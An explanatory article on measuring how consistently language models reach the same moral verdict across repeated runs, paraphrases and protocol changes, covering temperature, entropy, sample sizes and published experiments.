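# Stability of AI moral conclusions across repeated independent reasoning

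## What it means to ask an AI the same moral question again

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reason through a moral dilemma in writing and end with a verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong". It can then answer the same dilemma any number of times without any memory of its earlier answers. Researchers can't repeat a question this way with a person, who remembers the first answer. The stability of AI moral conclusions is how much the verdicts agree across these repetitions, and researchers measure it to learn how much weight to give a single answer.

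In an invented case, a doctor has promised to keep a patient's diagnosis secret. The diagnosis is a dangerous genetic condition, and the patient's sister does not know that she is also at risk. Someone asks a language model whether the doctor should tell her. The model writes two pages of reasoning, concludes "disclose" and gives its confidence as 97%. The same person then asks the question twenty more times, each time in a new conversation. Twelve of the twenty answers are "disclose".

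A run is one complete pass from prompt through reasoning to verdict, and the 97% is the first run's stated confidence. Each of the twenty repetitions is a restart, a new run with no access to the earlier ones. "Disclose" has a verdict share of 60% among them. The two percentages do not yet contradict each other, because stated confidence is a claim about how likely the verdict is to be right, while verdict share measures how often the model reaches it. A correct proof is still correct even if most attempts at it fail. But a reader who saw only the first run would not have known that eight others could reach a different verdict.

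### How a model produces a run

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, take the procedure apart. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

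$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread. The tutorial uses an example with four candidate tokens, which have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The highest-scoring token gets 64% of the probability at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. The lowest-scoring token gets 0.1% at 0.5 and 8% at 2. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

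A model's context is the text so far, including the instructions, the question, earlier turns of the conversation and what the model has already written in its answer. The context window is the limit on how much of this text the model can take in at once. A restart clears everything except the prompt.

Many current models reason at length before they answer, sometimes out of the user's sight. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this reasoning comes from the same token-by-token loop. In a standard network, randomness enters when the software draws a token, not during the network's internal computation. But an early draw can greatly affect the reasoning that follows. Suppose one run on the doctor's case opens with "The sister could die" and another with "The patient was promised". Each opening becomes part of the context, every later token depends on it, and a page later the two runs may be weighing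 different considerations.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single reasoning text is an inadequate sample of a model, because a prompt determines only a distribution over possible texts. In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, read a résumé and answered yes or no on whether to interview the candidate, 100 times per prompt. On eight of the prompts the answers were mixed, with 46% "yes" on average. The researchers chose those eight because the answers varied, so the figure shows that a model can split almost evenly when given the same prompt repeatedly, but not how often this happens.

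At a temperature of zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, which should make every run identical, but in practice runs often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a token's score. A server changes that order depending on how many users' requests it is processing together, and when two tokens are almost tied, a different last digit can swap their ranking. With routines that keep the order constant, all 1,000 texts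 were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same numerical explanation and treats nondeterminism as still a problem for anyone who relies on repeatable output.

Setting the temperature to zero can also hide variation in a model's moral verdicts. If the doctor's case came down to one token, with "disclose" at 60% and "keep the secret" at 40%, sampling at temperature 1 would return both verdicts in about that proportion. At temperature zero, nearly every run would return "disclose". Twenty agreeing runs at that setting may be no better evidence of stability than a single run, so a test of stability has to use a temperature above zero.

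### Kinds of restart

"The same question" can mean exactly the same text or only the same moral problem. Experimenters therefore repeat questions in several ways, each keeping something different fixed. The table lists these ways from the smallest change to the largest.

| What the experimenter does | In the doctor's case | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Resamples the same prompt | Sends the identical text again | Everything except the random draws and the server's rounding |
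| Paraphrases | "Promised secrecy" becomes "gave her word not to tell" | Facts, narrator, way of asking, model |
| Changes the protocol | Asks for reasons before the verdict, or for free advice instead of a choice between two options | The story word for word, and the model |
| Changes the narrator or point of view | A bystander tells the story instead of the doctor | The events, the way of asking, the model |
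| Asks again in the same conversation (no restart) | Replies "think it through once more" | The model and the facts, but the first answer is now part of the prompt |
| Asks another model | Sends the original text to a different company's system | The prompt alone |

Plain resampling measures the noise floor, the rate at which a model's verdicts differ when nothing has changed. This rate varies considerably by model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), identical moral prompts sent again days or weeks later drew the same answer 97.5% of the time from Claude Haiku, 98.8% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% from a model listed as Luna. Any wider comparison, such as one between different wordings, needs to be read against the model's noise floor. If a rewording changed 14% of verdicts, that would be far above Sonnet's 1.2% noise floor but within Luna's 14.4%.

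The flip rate is the share of cases in which changing the prompt changes the verdict. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured it on medical dilemmas similar to the invented one. Three frontier models chose between two courses of action ten times for each version of a dilemma. The experimenters reworded the phrases that expressed the competing values, replacing between a fifth and all of the words. Flip rates stayed below 9%, against a noise floor of 3%, a difference the paper treats as statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the experimenters reversed the ethical content of the phrases, flip rates rose sharply, as they should. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found similar stability in five model families, which returned the same verdict on nine or ten of ten reworded pairs, though ten pairs is a small sample.

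Changing the protocol means presenting the same dilemma to the model in a different way. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They asked for the verdict before the explanation, then the reverse; moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where an operator puts standing instructions; and sent the dilemma with no instructions, using another model to sort the advice into verdicts. These changes add no moral evidence, but they can still affect how the model produces its answer. When the verdict comes first, the written explanation cannot influence it, because each token depends only on the tokens before it.

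A change in point of view is harder to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote first-person accounts as stories about "the main person" without changing the events. They concede that this may change how much agency or intent a reader sees in someone, and both affect blame. Whether a changed verdict here counts as a fault is itself a moral question.

Asking "are you sure?" in the same chat, as people often do, is a poor substitute for asking the question again in a new one. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reasoned about and answered questions about images over several rounds, with all their earlier reasoning and answers still in view. After a single round, the probability of the repeated answer rose close to its maximum, but accuracy did not improve. The paper describes this confidence as "not earned". The questions were not moral, but the mechanism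 does not depend on the subject. A chatbot's memory feature can cause the same problem in a new chat if it brings in notes from an earlier one.

Every run of a model uses the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, so a mistake in the weights can turn up in every run. The runs are independent only in the sense that no run has access to another's output. A second model has different weights. Pairs of the four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared, all now more than a year old, agreed on 63% to 77% of the dilemmas.

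### Robust verdicts, idiosyncratic verdicts and runaway certainty

A verdict is robust if it survives changes that should not matter, and idiosyncratic if it depends on accidents of a particular run, such as which consideration came up first. A robust verdict should still change when morally relevant facts change. If the sister's risk turned out to be trivial, for example, a model that still answered "disclose" would be insensitive to the facts.

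A robust verdict can still be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency and validity separately, and a model can pass the consistency test but fail the validity tests. The consistency test checks whether a verdict stays the same when the options appear in reverse order. The validity tests check, among other things, whether a judgment holds up when the person asking supplies slanted premises and whether a model picks the accepted moral of a fable.

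*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) notes two common ways researchers gauge a model's uncertainty: measuring how much the meaning of its answers varies, and asking it for a number. A number such as 97% is more text, generated the same way as the rest of the model's answer, and it can be nearly constant. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) collected 31 responses to moral dilemmas from one small model. All 31 contained a confidence rating, and in one of the two sets of prompts every rating was 8 or 9 out of 10. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked for a percentage give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

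Runaway certainty is confidence that rises during reasoning without a matching gain in grounds. It differs from confidence that is always near the top, which is uninformative but doesn't rise. If the reasoning on the doctor's case turned up an overlooked fact, such as that early treatment would save the sister, that would justify higher confidence. But if a run opens by calling the conflict hard, restates the danger to the sister four times in different words and closes at 97%, its certainty has grown without any new grounds.

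*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of a model becoming more confident without learning anything new. While reasoning about a factual question, the model moves from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and the date is wrong. One proposed mechanism is lock-in, in which an early leaning shapes the later text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) models this as confidence rising while the chance of being right stays the same. But *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning went with lower stated confidence on tasks with several correct solutions.

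The doctor's case therefore raises two questions. Does the AI reach the verdict "disclose" consistently, or only in some runs? And can how much the verdicts differ across restarts (which several formulas can measure) show when the AI is more certain in a run than it has grounds to be?

### Why moral verdicts are harder to test than sums

Suppose the question had been 17 × 24. If twelve restarts gave 408 and eight gave something else, anyone could check that the twelve were right. The model's stated confidence could also be checked over many arithmetic problems. Answers given with 97% confidence should be right about 97% of the time, and if they are right less often, the model is overconfident by a measurable amount.

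Developers score mathematical and moral answers differently when they train models. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a program compares each mathematical answer symbolically with the known solution and gives a fixed reward if they match. Moral answers have no such solution to be compared with, so the model in training acts as judge and estimates whether each answer meets criteria supplied with the question. Its own moral leanings can therefore affect the score.

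Benchmarks of moral reasoning also have to use stand-ins. Some compare verdicts with human-assigned labels, which *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) calls "putative" ground truth. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing tests mostly measure whether a model matches human judgments. *MoReBench* (2025) instead grades the reasoning against a list of criteria. For the doctor's case, one criterion might be whether the reasoning includes the option of persuading the patient to tell the sister herself. Two experts can agree that a text meets that criterion and still disagree about what the doctor should do.

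van Nuenen and Sachdeva go so far as to call correctness "undefined" in normative judgment. That is a stronger claim than the difficulty requires, and many philosophers would reject it. There may be a right answer about the doctor. Some moral questions have answers that hardly anyone disputes, and on those an experimenter can score the runs much as with sums. On the contested ones there is usually no agreed answer to score against, whatever the truth may be. No one can take the model's past verdicts on broken confidences, count how many were right and learn what its 97% is worth. The tally of twelve against eight needs no answer key, which makes it available exactly where the ordinary check on confidence is missing, and leaves it unable to settle which side is correct.

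## Measuring how far the verdicts differ

The twelve verdicts for disclosure and eight against came from sending one wording of the doctor's case twenty times. A fuller test uses several wordings, and the experimenter's choices at each step can enlarge or shrink the spread of verdicts.

### From a dilemma to a tally

The experimenter first fixes the question and the verdict categories. Asked "Should the doctor tell the sister?", a model may advise the doctor to press the patient first and disclose only if the patient refuses. If the only categories are "disclose" and "keep the secret", that advice may go into a different one each time, and then part of the spread comes from the categories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used five categories for their Reddit dilemmas: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the model gives no verdict. The experimenter should choose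 the categories before reading any answers, because merging two of them afterwards can turn a split into a consensus.

The next step is to produce paraphrases, perhaps ten, and check each one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model produce nearly 30,000 altered versions of their dilemmas. Two people then read 100 of these and answered five yes-or-no questions about each, covering whether the core conflict had survived, whether anything else had changed and whether the text read naturally. Both found the conflict intact in all 100, and 94 passed every check. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) relied mainly on software, keeping only paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on ParaScore, a measure that is higher when a paraphrase uses different words but keeps the meaning.

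The next step is to run each wording several times, each time in a clean context and at a temperature above zero. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 28 models for MoralChoice, described in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They sent one question at a time and reset the context after each. They also recorded the time of each query, because a company can change a model during a survey.

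The experimenter then sorts the answers into the categories, computes the spread and compares it with the noise floor. Sorting takes no effort when the model had to pick from a list, but it is the hardest step when the model gave free-form advice.

### Verdict share, flip rate and normalised entropy

Calculating a verdict share only requires counting verdicts, but a flip rate also needs a reference verdict for the original text, and the choice of reference affects the result. If "disclose" has a true share of 60%, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An experimenter who used a single run as the reference could therefore record a 48% flip rate for a rewording that had no effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead used the most common verdict of three runs, and excluded 40 dilemmas on which all three verdicts differed.

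The noise floor has to use the same definition of a change as the flip rate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's floor is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all agree, which averaged 8.3%. Trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and they read this as noise. But their study counts a flip when one new run differs from the majority of three earlier ones, which happens less often than some disagreement among three. Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q = 1-p$. Three runs fail to agree with probability $3pq$. A fourth run on the unchanged text differs from their majority with probability $pq(1+4pq)$, which is between a third and two thirds as large. A floor that used the study's definition of a flip would therefore be roughly 3% to 6%, though the exact figure would differ with five categories. The 7.5% flip rate may therefore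 include a small real effect of the trivial edits.

Neither verdict share nor flip rate describes a split among several verdicts very well. For that, researchers use entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of outcomes is distributed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of their dilemmas fifteen times each and computed the normalised form:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

$K$ is the number of categories and $p_k$ is the share of runs in category $k$. An empty category adds 0 to the sum. The sum can't exceed $\ln K$, so dividing by $\ln K$ gives a result between 0, when all runs fall in one category, and 1, when the runs are spread evenly over all the categories.

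If fifteen runs split 12/2/1, with two of the five categories empty, the shares are 0.8, 0.133 and 0.067. Their entropy terms, $-p \ln p$, are 0.179, 0.269 and 0.181, which sum to 0.628 before rounding. Dividing by $\ln 5$, or 1.609, gives a normalised entropy of 0.39. The table compares this split with other ways fifteen runs could divide.

| Split of fifteen runs | Largest verdict share | Normalised entropy (five categories) |
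|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 0 |
| 14/1 | 93% | 0.15 |
| 12/3 | 80% | 0.31 |
| 12/2/1 | 80% | 0.39 |
| 8/7 | 53% | 0.43 |
| 3/3/3/3/3 | 20% | 1 |

The 12/2/1 and 8/7 splits have nearly the same entropy, although one has a clear leading verdict and the other is almost a tie. A study that reports entropy should therefore also report the share of each verdict. The entropy value also depends on how many categories the experimenter allowed. The doctor case's 12/8 split has a value of 0.97 with two categories and 0.42 with five, so entropies from studies with different category sets aren't comparable.

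Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart two verdicts are. Verdicts split between "the narrator is at fault" and "everyone is at fault" can have the same entropy as verdicts split between "the narrator is at fault" and "the other party is at fault", but only the second split changes whether the narrator is blamed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore also counted how many flips moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or back.

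### How many runs are enough

Suppose all twenty restarts had ended in "disclose". The model could still have a tendency to dissent that twenty runs missed. If it dissents with probability $q$ on each run, the chance of seeing no dissent in twenty runs is $(1-q)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is 0.139. Twenty unanimous runs therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only dissent rates above about 14%. With three unanimous runs the upper bound is 63%, and with ten it is 26%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 unanimous runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

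The same limit applies to checks on paraphrases. If the moral conflict is intact in all 100 paraphrases of a random sample, it could still be damaged in almost 3% of the whole set, or several hundred of nearly 30,000 paraphrases.

A split verdict is even harder to estimate precisely. If twelve of twenty runs end in "disclose", the 95% interval for its true share is about 39% to 78% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). That range includes shares below half, so twenty runs aren't enough to show that "disclose" is the model's more common answer. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points takes around 90 runs, and to within five points around 370.

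These numbers concern one dilemma. A study that runs 1,000 dilemmas three times each can estimate a model's average noise floor quite accurately, but it provides very little information about any single dilemma, such as the doctor's.

Small samples also bias entropy downwards, since a verdict that comes up once in thirty runs will probably not appear in ten. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this on factual questions by comparing estimates from ten runs with a reference value from a hundred. They borrowed a remedy from ecologists, who face the same problem when they count species. The ecologists' method, the Chao–Shen estimator, first estimates what fraction of the possibilities the sample has covered:

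$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs and $f_1$ is the number of categories that came up exactly once. For the 12/2/1 split this is 1 − 1/15, or 93%. The estimator multiplies every share by that fraction, and divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a category of that size would appear in the sample. This gives the rarest verdicts more weight and raises the normalised entropy from 0.39 to about 0.50. McCabe and colleagues found that the correction brought ten-run estimates closer to the reference on all twenty of their pairings of model and question set, and that their own modified version came closer still.

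### Variation within a wording and between wordings

Two hypothetical models are each run many times on each of ten wordings of the doctor's case, and each returns "disclose" in half of its runs. The first model splits 50–50 on every wording, while the second returns "disclose" every time on five wordings and never on the other five.

The verdict share and the entropy are identical for the two. What separates them is where the variation comes from. Code "disclose" as 1 and any other verdict as 0, and let $p_j$ be the share of "disclose" on wording $j$ and $\bar p$ the average over $J$ wordings. The total variance then divides exactly into two parts:

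$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j) + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}(p_j-\bar p)^2$$

The first part is variation within wordings and the second is variation between them. The total is 0.25 for both models, but all of it lies within wordings for the first model and between wordings for the second. The first model has no settled answer under any wording, while the second always gives the same answer to the same wording but can change its answer when the wording changes. A user who tested the second model by repeatedly sending the same text would see perfect agreement and could easily mistake it for a settled view.

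With only a few runs per wording, chance alone makes the wordings look different. If the first model had ten runs on each wording, the observed shares would commonly range from 30% to 70%, and a naive calculation would attribute about a tenth of the variance to wording even though wording had no effect. The experimenter can estimate this excess and subtract it. With only one run per wording, no calculation can separate the variance due to wording from the variance between runs of the same wording.

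The within-wording correlation, $\rho$ (rho), is the share of the total variance that lies between wordings. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. It is about 0.5 for a model that answers "disclose" 85% of the time on half of the wordings and 15% of the time on the other half.

This correlation determines how much a set of runs is worth. If runs on the same wording tend to agree, each additional one partly repeats what the earlier ones showed. Survey statisticians, who have the same difficulty when they interview several members of one household, use this formula for $n$ runs with $m$ on each wording:

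$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If verdicts on the same wording have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs on each of ten wordings are equivalent to 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent runs. The 95% margin on a verdict share of 50% is then 23 points either way, compared with 10 points for 100 independent runs. More runs on the same ten wordings would barely help, since 1,000 runs are equivalent to just under 20 independent ones, and 20 is the limit. A hundred wordings with one run each would count as 100 independent runs, but variation between wordings couldn't be separated from variation between runs on the same wording. Fifty wordings with two runs each are equivalent to 67 independent runs and allow that separation.

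The discount applies when the ten wordings represent all the ways someone might put the question. If an experimenter cares only about those ten wordings, all hundred runs count in full. Most studies are meant to apply more widely, but many ignore the discount. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations of language models, cites a finding from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that error margins that allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the usual ones.

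### Coding free-text answers

People who bring a dilemma to a chatbot rarely ask it to choose from a list. To test realistic advice, an experimenter has to let the model write freely and then decide what verdict each answer gives.

One method is to have people or another model sort the answers into fixed categories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a model and checked the scheme by having two people code a sample of 100 responses weighted toward ambiguous ones. Using all five categories, the two people agreed on 66% of the responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When they only had to decide whether the advice blamed the narrator, agreement rose to 89% and kappa to 0.76.

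If two careful readers label a third of the same texts differently, some of the measured changes in a model's verdict will come from the labelling, even where the advice was the same. Asking only whether the narrator is to blame gives a more trustworthy flip rate than the five-way classification. Anyone repeating the study also needs to know which model did the coding, but the paper names GPT-4.1-mini in its methods section and Gemini in its tables.

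Another method lets the categories emerge from the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as a drug target that changes from one run to the next. Comparing exact wording would not do, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Their procedure has three steps:

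1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups. In the simple "discrete" version, each group's probability is its share of the answers, so the formula is the one above without the division by $\ln K$.

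Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with the entropy of the exact text across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Given one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy ranked the wrong one as more uncertain about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for exact-text entropy. The tasks were trivia, science and arithmetic questions whose answers they could check. Nobody can validate the measure this way on the doctor's case, so high semantic entropy there would show that the advice varies in meaning, but not that any of it is mistaken.

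The grouping step also needs care with moral advice. "The doctor should tell the sister" implies "the doctor should tell the sister if the patient won't", but the second doesn't imply the first, so the procedure puts them in different groups. Whether they count as different verdicts depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem with a factual question. Asked when a television service launched, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Their method treated these as two answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

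Long answers are also harder to group, because two long answers almost never imply each other exactly. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in biographies by breaking each text into single claims and testing them one by one. For a dilemma, the experimenter can extract the final recommendation from each run and group only the recommendations.

McCabe and colleagues describe two later refinements, Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, which were reported to detect wrong answers better but require the analyst to choose more settings. They also found that an estimate of how many distinct meanings a model could produce identified wrong answers about as well as most of the elaborate measures. That number is much easier to explain to someone outside the field.

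### Two early measures of moral consistency

Two research groups built consistency measures specifically for moral questions before most of this work was done. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the designs of the measures are still instructive.

In MoralChoice, Scherrer and colleagues gave each model a short scenario and two possible actions. They put each scenario in six forms by combining three question templates with both orders of the actions. These forms mostly vary the protocol and keep the story the same. They ran each form five times if the scenario had an obvious answer and ten times if it did not, so each scenario took 30 or 60 runs per model.

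They then computed QF-E, the average entropy of the verdicts within each form, and QF-C, which is 1 minus the average divergence of the forms from their combined distribution. The entropy of all the runs together equals the average entropy within forms plus that average divergence, so the two measures split the uncertainty as the variance formula does. In bits, the first invented model above would score 1 on both measures and the second would score 0 on both. Scherrer and colleagues found the second pattern, certain within each form but inconsistent across forms, hard to interpret, because such a model seems to hold a definite belief that changes with the form of the question.

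Some of their choices affect the scores. With only five runs per form, a model that truly split 50–50 on all six forms would on average show a within-form entropy of about 0.83 and a consistency of about 0.86, instead of 1 for both, so it would look more certain and less consistent than it is. When a model gave no usable answer to a form, they recorded its share as 0.5, so the scores don't distinguish a refusal from an even split. They also weighted all the templates equally, and they acknowledge that a different weighting could lead to different conclusions, because nobody knows how often real users use each phrasing.

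SaGE, by Bonagiri and colleagues, scores free-text answers. A model answers five paraphrases of a moral question. A language model then writes a "rule of thumb" for each answer, a short general principle that the answer seems to follow. Software converts each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that rules with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The score depends on how far apart the five embeddings are.

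*Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of the work, presents the arithmetic most clearly. The score is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the average distance between the answers and an entropy that reflects how evenly the distances are distributed. If all the answers are identical, the average distance is 0 and the score is 1. The formula printed in the later paper uses similarities instead of distances and, taken literally, would not give five identical answers a perfect score.

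Bonagiri and colleagues compared their scores with people's judgments of whether pairs of answers meant the same thing. The correlation was moderate, at 0.59 when the scores used rules of thumb and 0.56 when they used the answers themselves, against 0.52 for the best existing measure applied to answers. Unlike verdict share, SaGE can fall even when the verdict stays the same. Two runs may both reach the verdict "disclose", one out of concern for the sister's life and the other out of respect for her right to know, and yield different rules that lower the score. And because each paraphrase gets only one answer, SaGE can't show whether a model's answers vary on every wording or depend on the wording.

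### Faults in the design

Some testing mistakes make a model look less stable than it is, most commonly a paraphrase that changes the moral facts. If "the sister does not know that she is at risk" becomes "nobody has told the sister that she is at risk", the new version suggests that someone has been hiding the risk from her. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's trivial edits deleted an opening sentence in which a narrator gave her age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Those details could well matter because the post was about body image, so it would be wrong to count the changed verdicts as instability. Someone who knows the purpose of the test should compare each paraphrase with the original and ask whether a reasonable person could judge the two differently.

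Other faults make a model look more stable than it is. One is using a single model to write all the paraphrases, which may then share its vocabulary and sentence rhythm and vary less than paraphrases by different people would. SaGE used only Vicuna-13b for its paraphrases, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did exclude Gemini from the models giving verdicts, because a model may favour text in its own style, but they accept that Gemini's style could still have had some influence. Using several models and a few human writers is an easy precaution.

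Leakage between runs also makes the verdicts look more stable than they are. It can come from a chatbot's memory feature, or from an experimenter who puts all ten paraphrases in a single prompt to save money. An experimenter can test for leakage by putting an odd code word in one run and asking for it in the next.

The last mistake is to treat agreement at temperature zero as certainty. Repeated runs at that setting have a within-wording correlation close to 1, so later runs add little information to the first. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* ran three of its five model families at temperature zero and took three samples per scenario. It correctly treats these samples as a check on noise in single calls and does not claim to have studied random variation.

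Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the variation between wordings either. Bonagiri and colleagues tested 500 questions at a range of temperatures, asking each one five times in identical wording and also in five paraphrases. As the temperature rose, answers to the identical wording grew less consistent, while consistency across the paraphrases hardly changed. An experimenter who used only identical wording could have produced almost any level of stability by choosing the temperature.

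## How stable AI moral verdicts have proved in experiments

Most of the evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who collected 2,939 Reddit posts from January to March 2025. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B each post and eleven altered versions of it, and obtained about 129,000 verdicts on the altered texts. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed. Its last three columns are based on only 100 unaltered posts per model, and newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

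| Model | Identical prompt (three runs not unanimous) | Surface edits | Persuasive hints | New point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system message | Free-text advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
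| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

### Running the identical prompt again

All four models gave fairly stable verdicts when the input stayed the same. Over fifteen runs on each of 200 posts, average normalised entropy was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's average is close to the 0.15 produced when fourteen of fifteen verdicts agree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which favours the most likely verdict, and the models would probably have varied more at a temperature of 1.

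For *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, an independent researcher tested five newer models on 100 scenarios: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered each scenario three times with reasoning off and three times with it on. Gemini's reasoning was set to minimal and low instead of off and on. For each model and setting, the three yes-or-no verdicts differed on at most seven of the 100 scenarios, and in the steadiest settings they differed on none.

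Runs made on a single day can miss variation between days. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered "yes" to one wording in 30% of 1,000 runs. On 14 March, the same version of the model answered "yes" to the same wording in 14% of 100 runs. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the estimated range for the second rate is about 9% to 22%. The rate held steady within each session. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model, but the study did not record the identifier that might have confirmed this.

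### Which dilemmas are fragile

The spread of a model's verdicts on a dilemma helps predict whether its usual verdict will survive other changes. Suppose rewording the doctor's case halves the odds of "disclose". A model that gave this verdict in 98% of runs would still give it in 96%, but one that gave it in 60% would fall to 43%, and its most common verdict would change.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the 200 posts that they had run fifteen times to test whether entropy predicts flips. A stray verdict in the first run would both raise the entropy and make later verdicts look like flips, so they computed entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, which means that entropy accounted for about a twentieth of the variation in flip rates at the low end and about a quarter at the high end. The paper's abstract gives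 a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, perhaps from an analysis that did not keep the runs apart, and the lower figures are safer to rely on.

In their statistical model, an altered text had a 15% to 25% chance of producing a different verdict when entropy was about 0.05, which means near-unanimity across identical prompts. The chance rose to between 35% and 55% at an entropy of 0.4, roughly that of a 12/2/1 split. A wide spread of verdicts is therefore a useful warning, but near-unanimity does not guarantee that a verdict will stay the same when the text is changed.

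Entropy is a poorer guide to which model will change its verdicts when the prompt changes. GPT-4.1 varied least on identical prompts, yet moving the instructions to the system message changed 39% of its verdicts, the highest rate of the four models. DeepSeek varied most on identical prompts, but the same move changed only 19% of its verdicts. The sampling may exaggerate GPT-4.1's figure, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced the 100 posts on that model's first verdicts, which over-represented posts that had received its less common verdicts. But on the same posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed only 21% of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

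### Rewording the story

Surface edits to the Reddit posts made little difference. Removing a sentence flipped 7.9% of verdicts, adding an irrelevant one flipped 8.1%, and changing a trivial detail flipped 6.9%. On 59% of the dilemmas, no surface edit changed any verdict.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, five newer models each gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of ten paraphrased pairs. The paper describes this as a surprising gain in robustness over older models, but ten pairs per model are too few to show a gain. A model with the 7.5% flip rate that van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured would give matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs 83% of the time. Together, the five models changed their verdicts on two of 50 pairs with reasoning off and on four, or 8%, with reasoning on.

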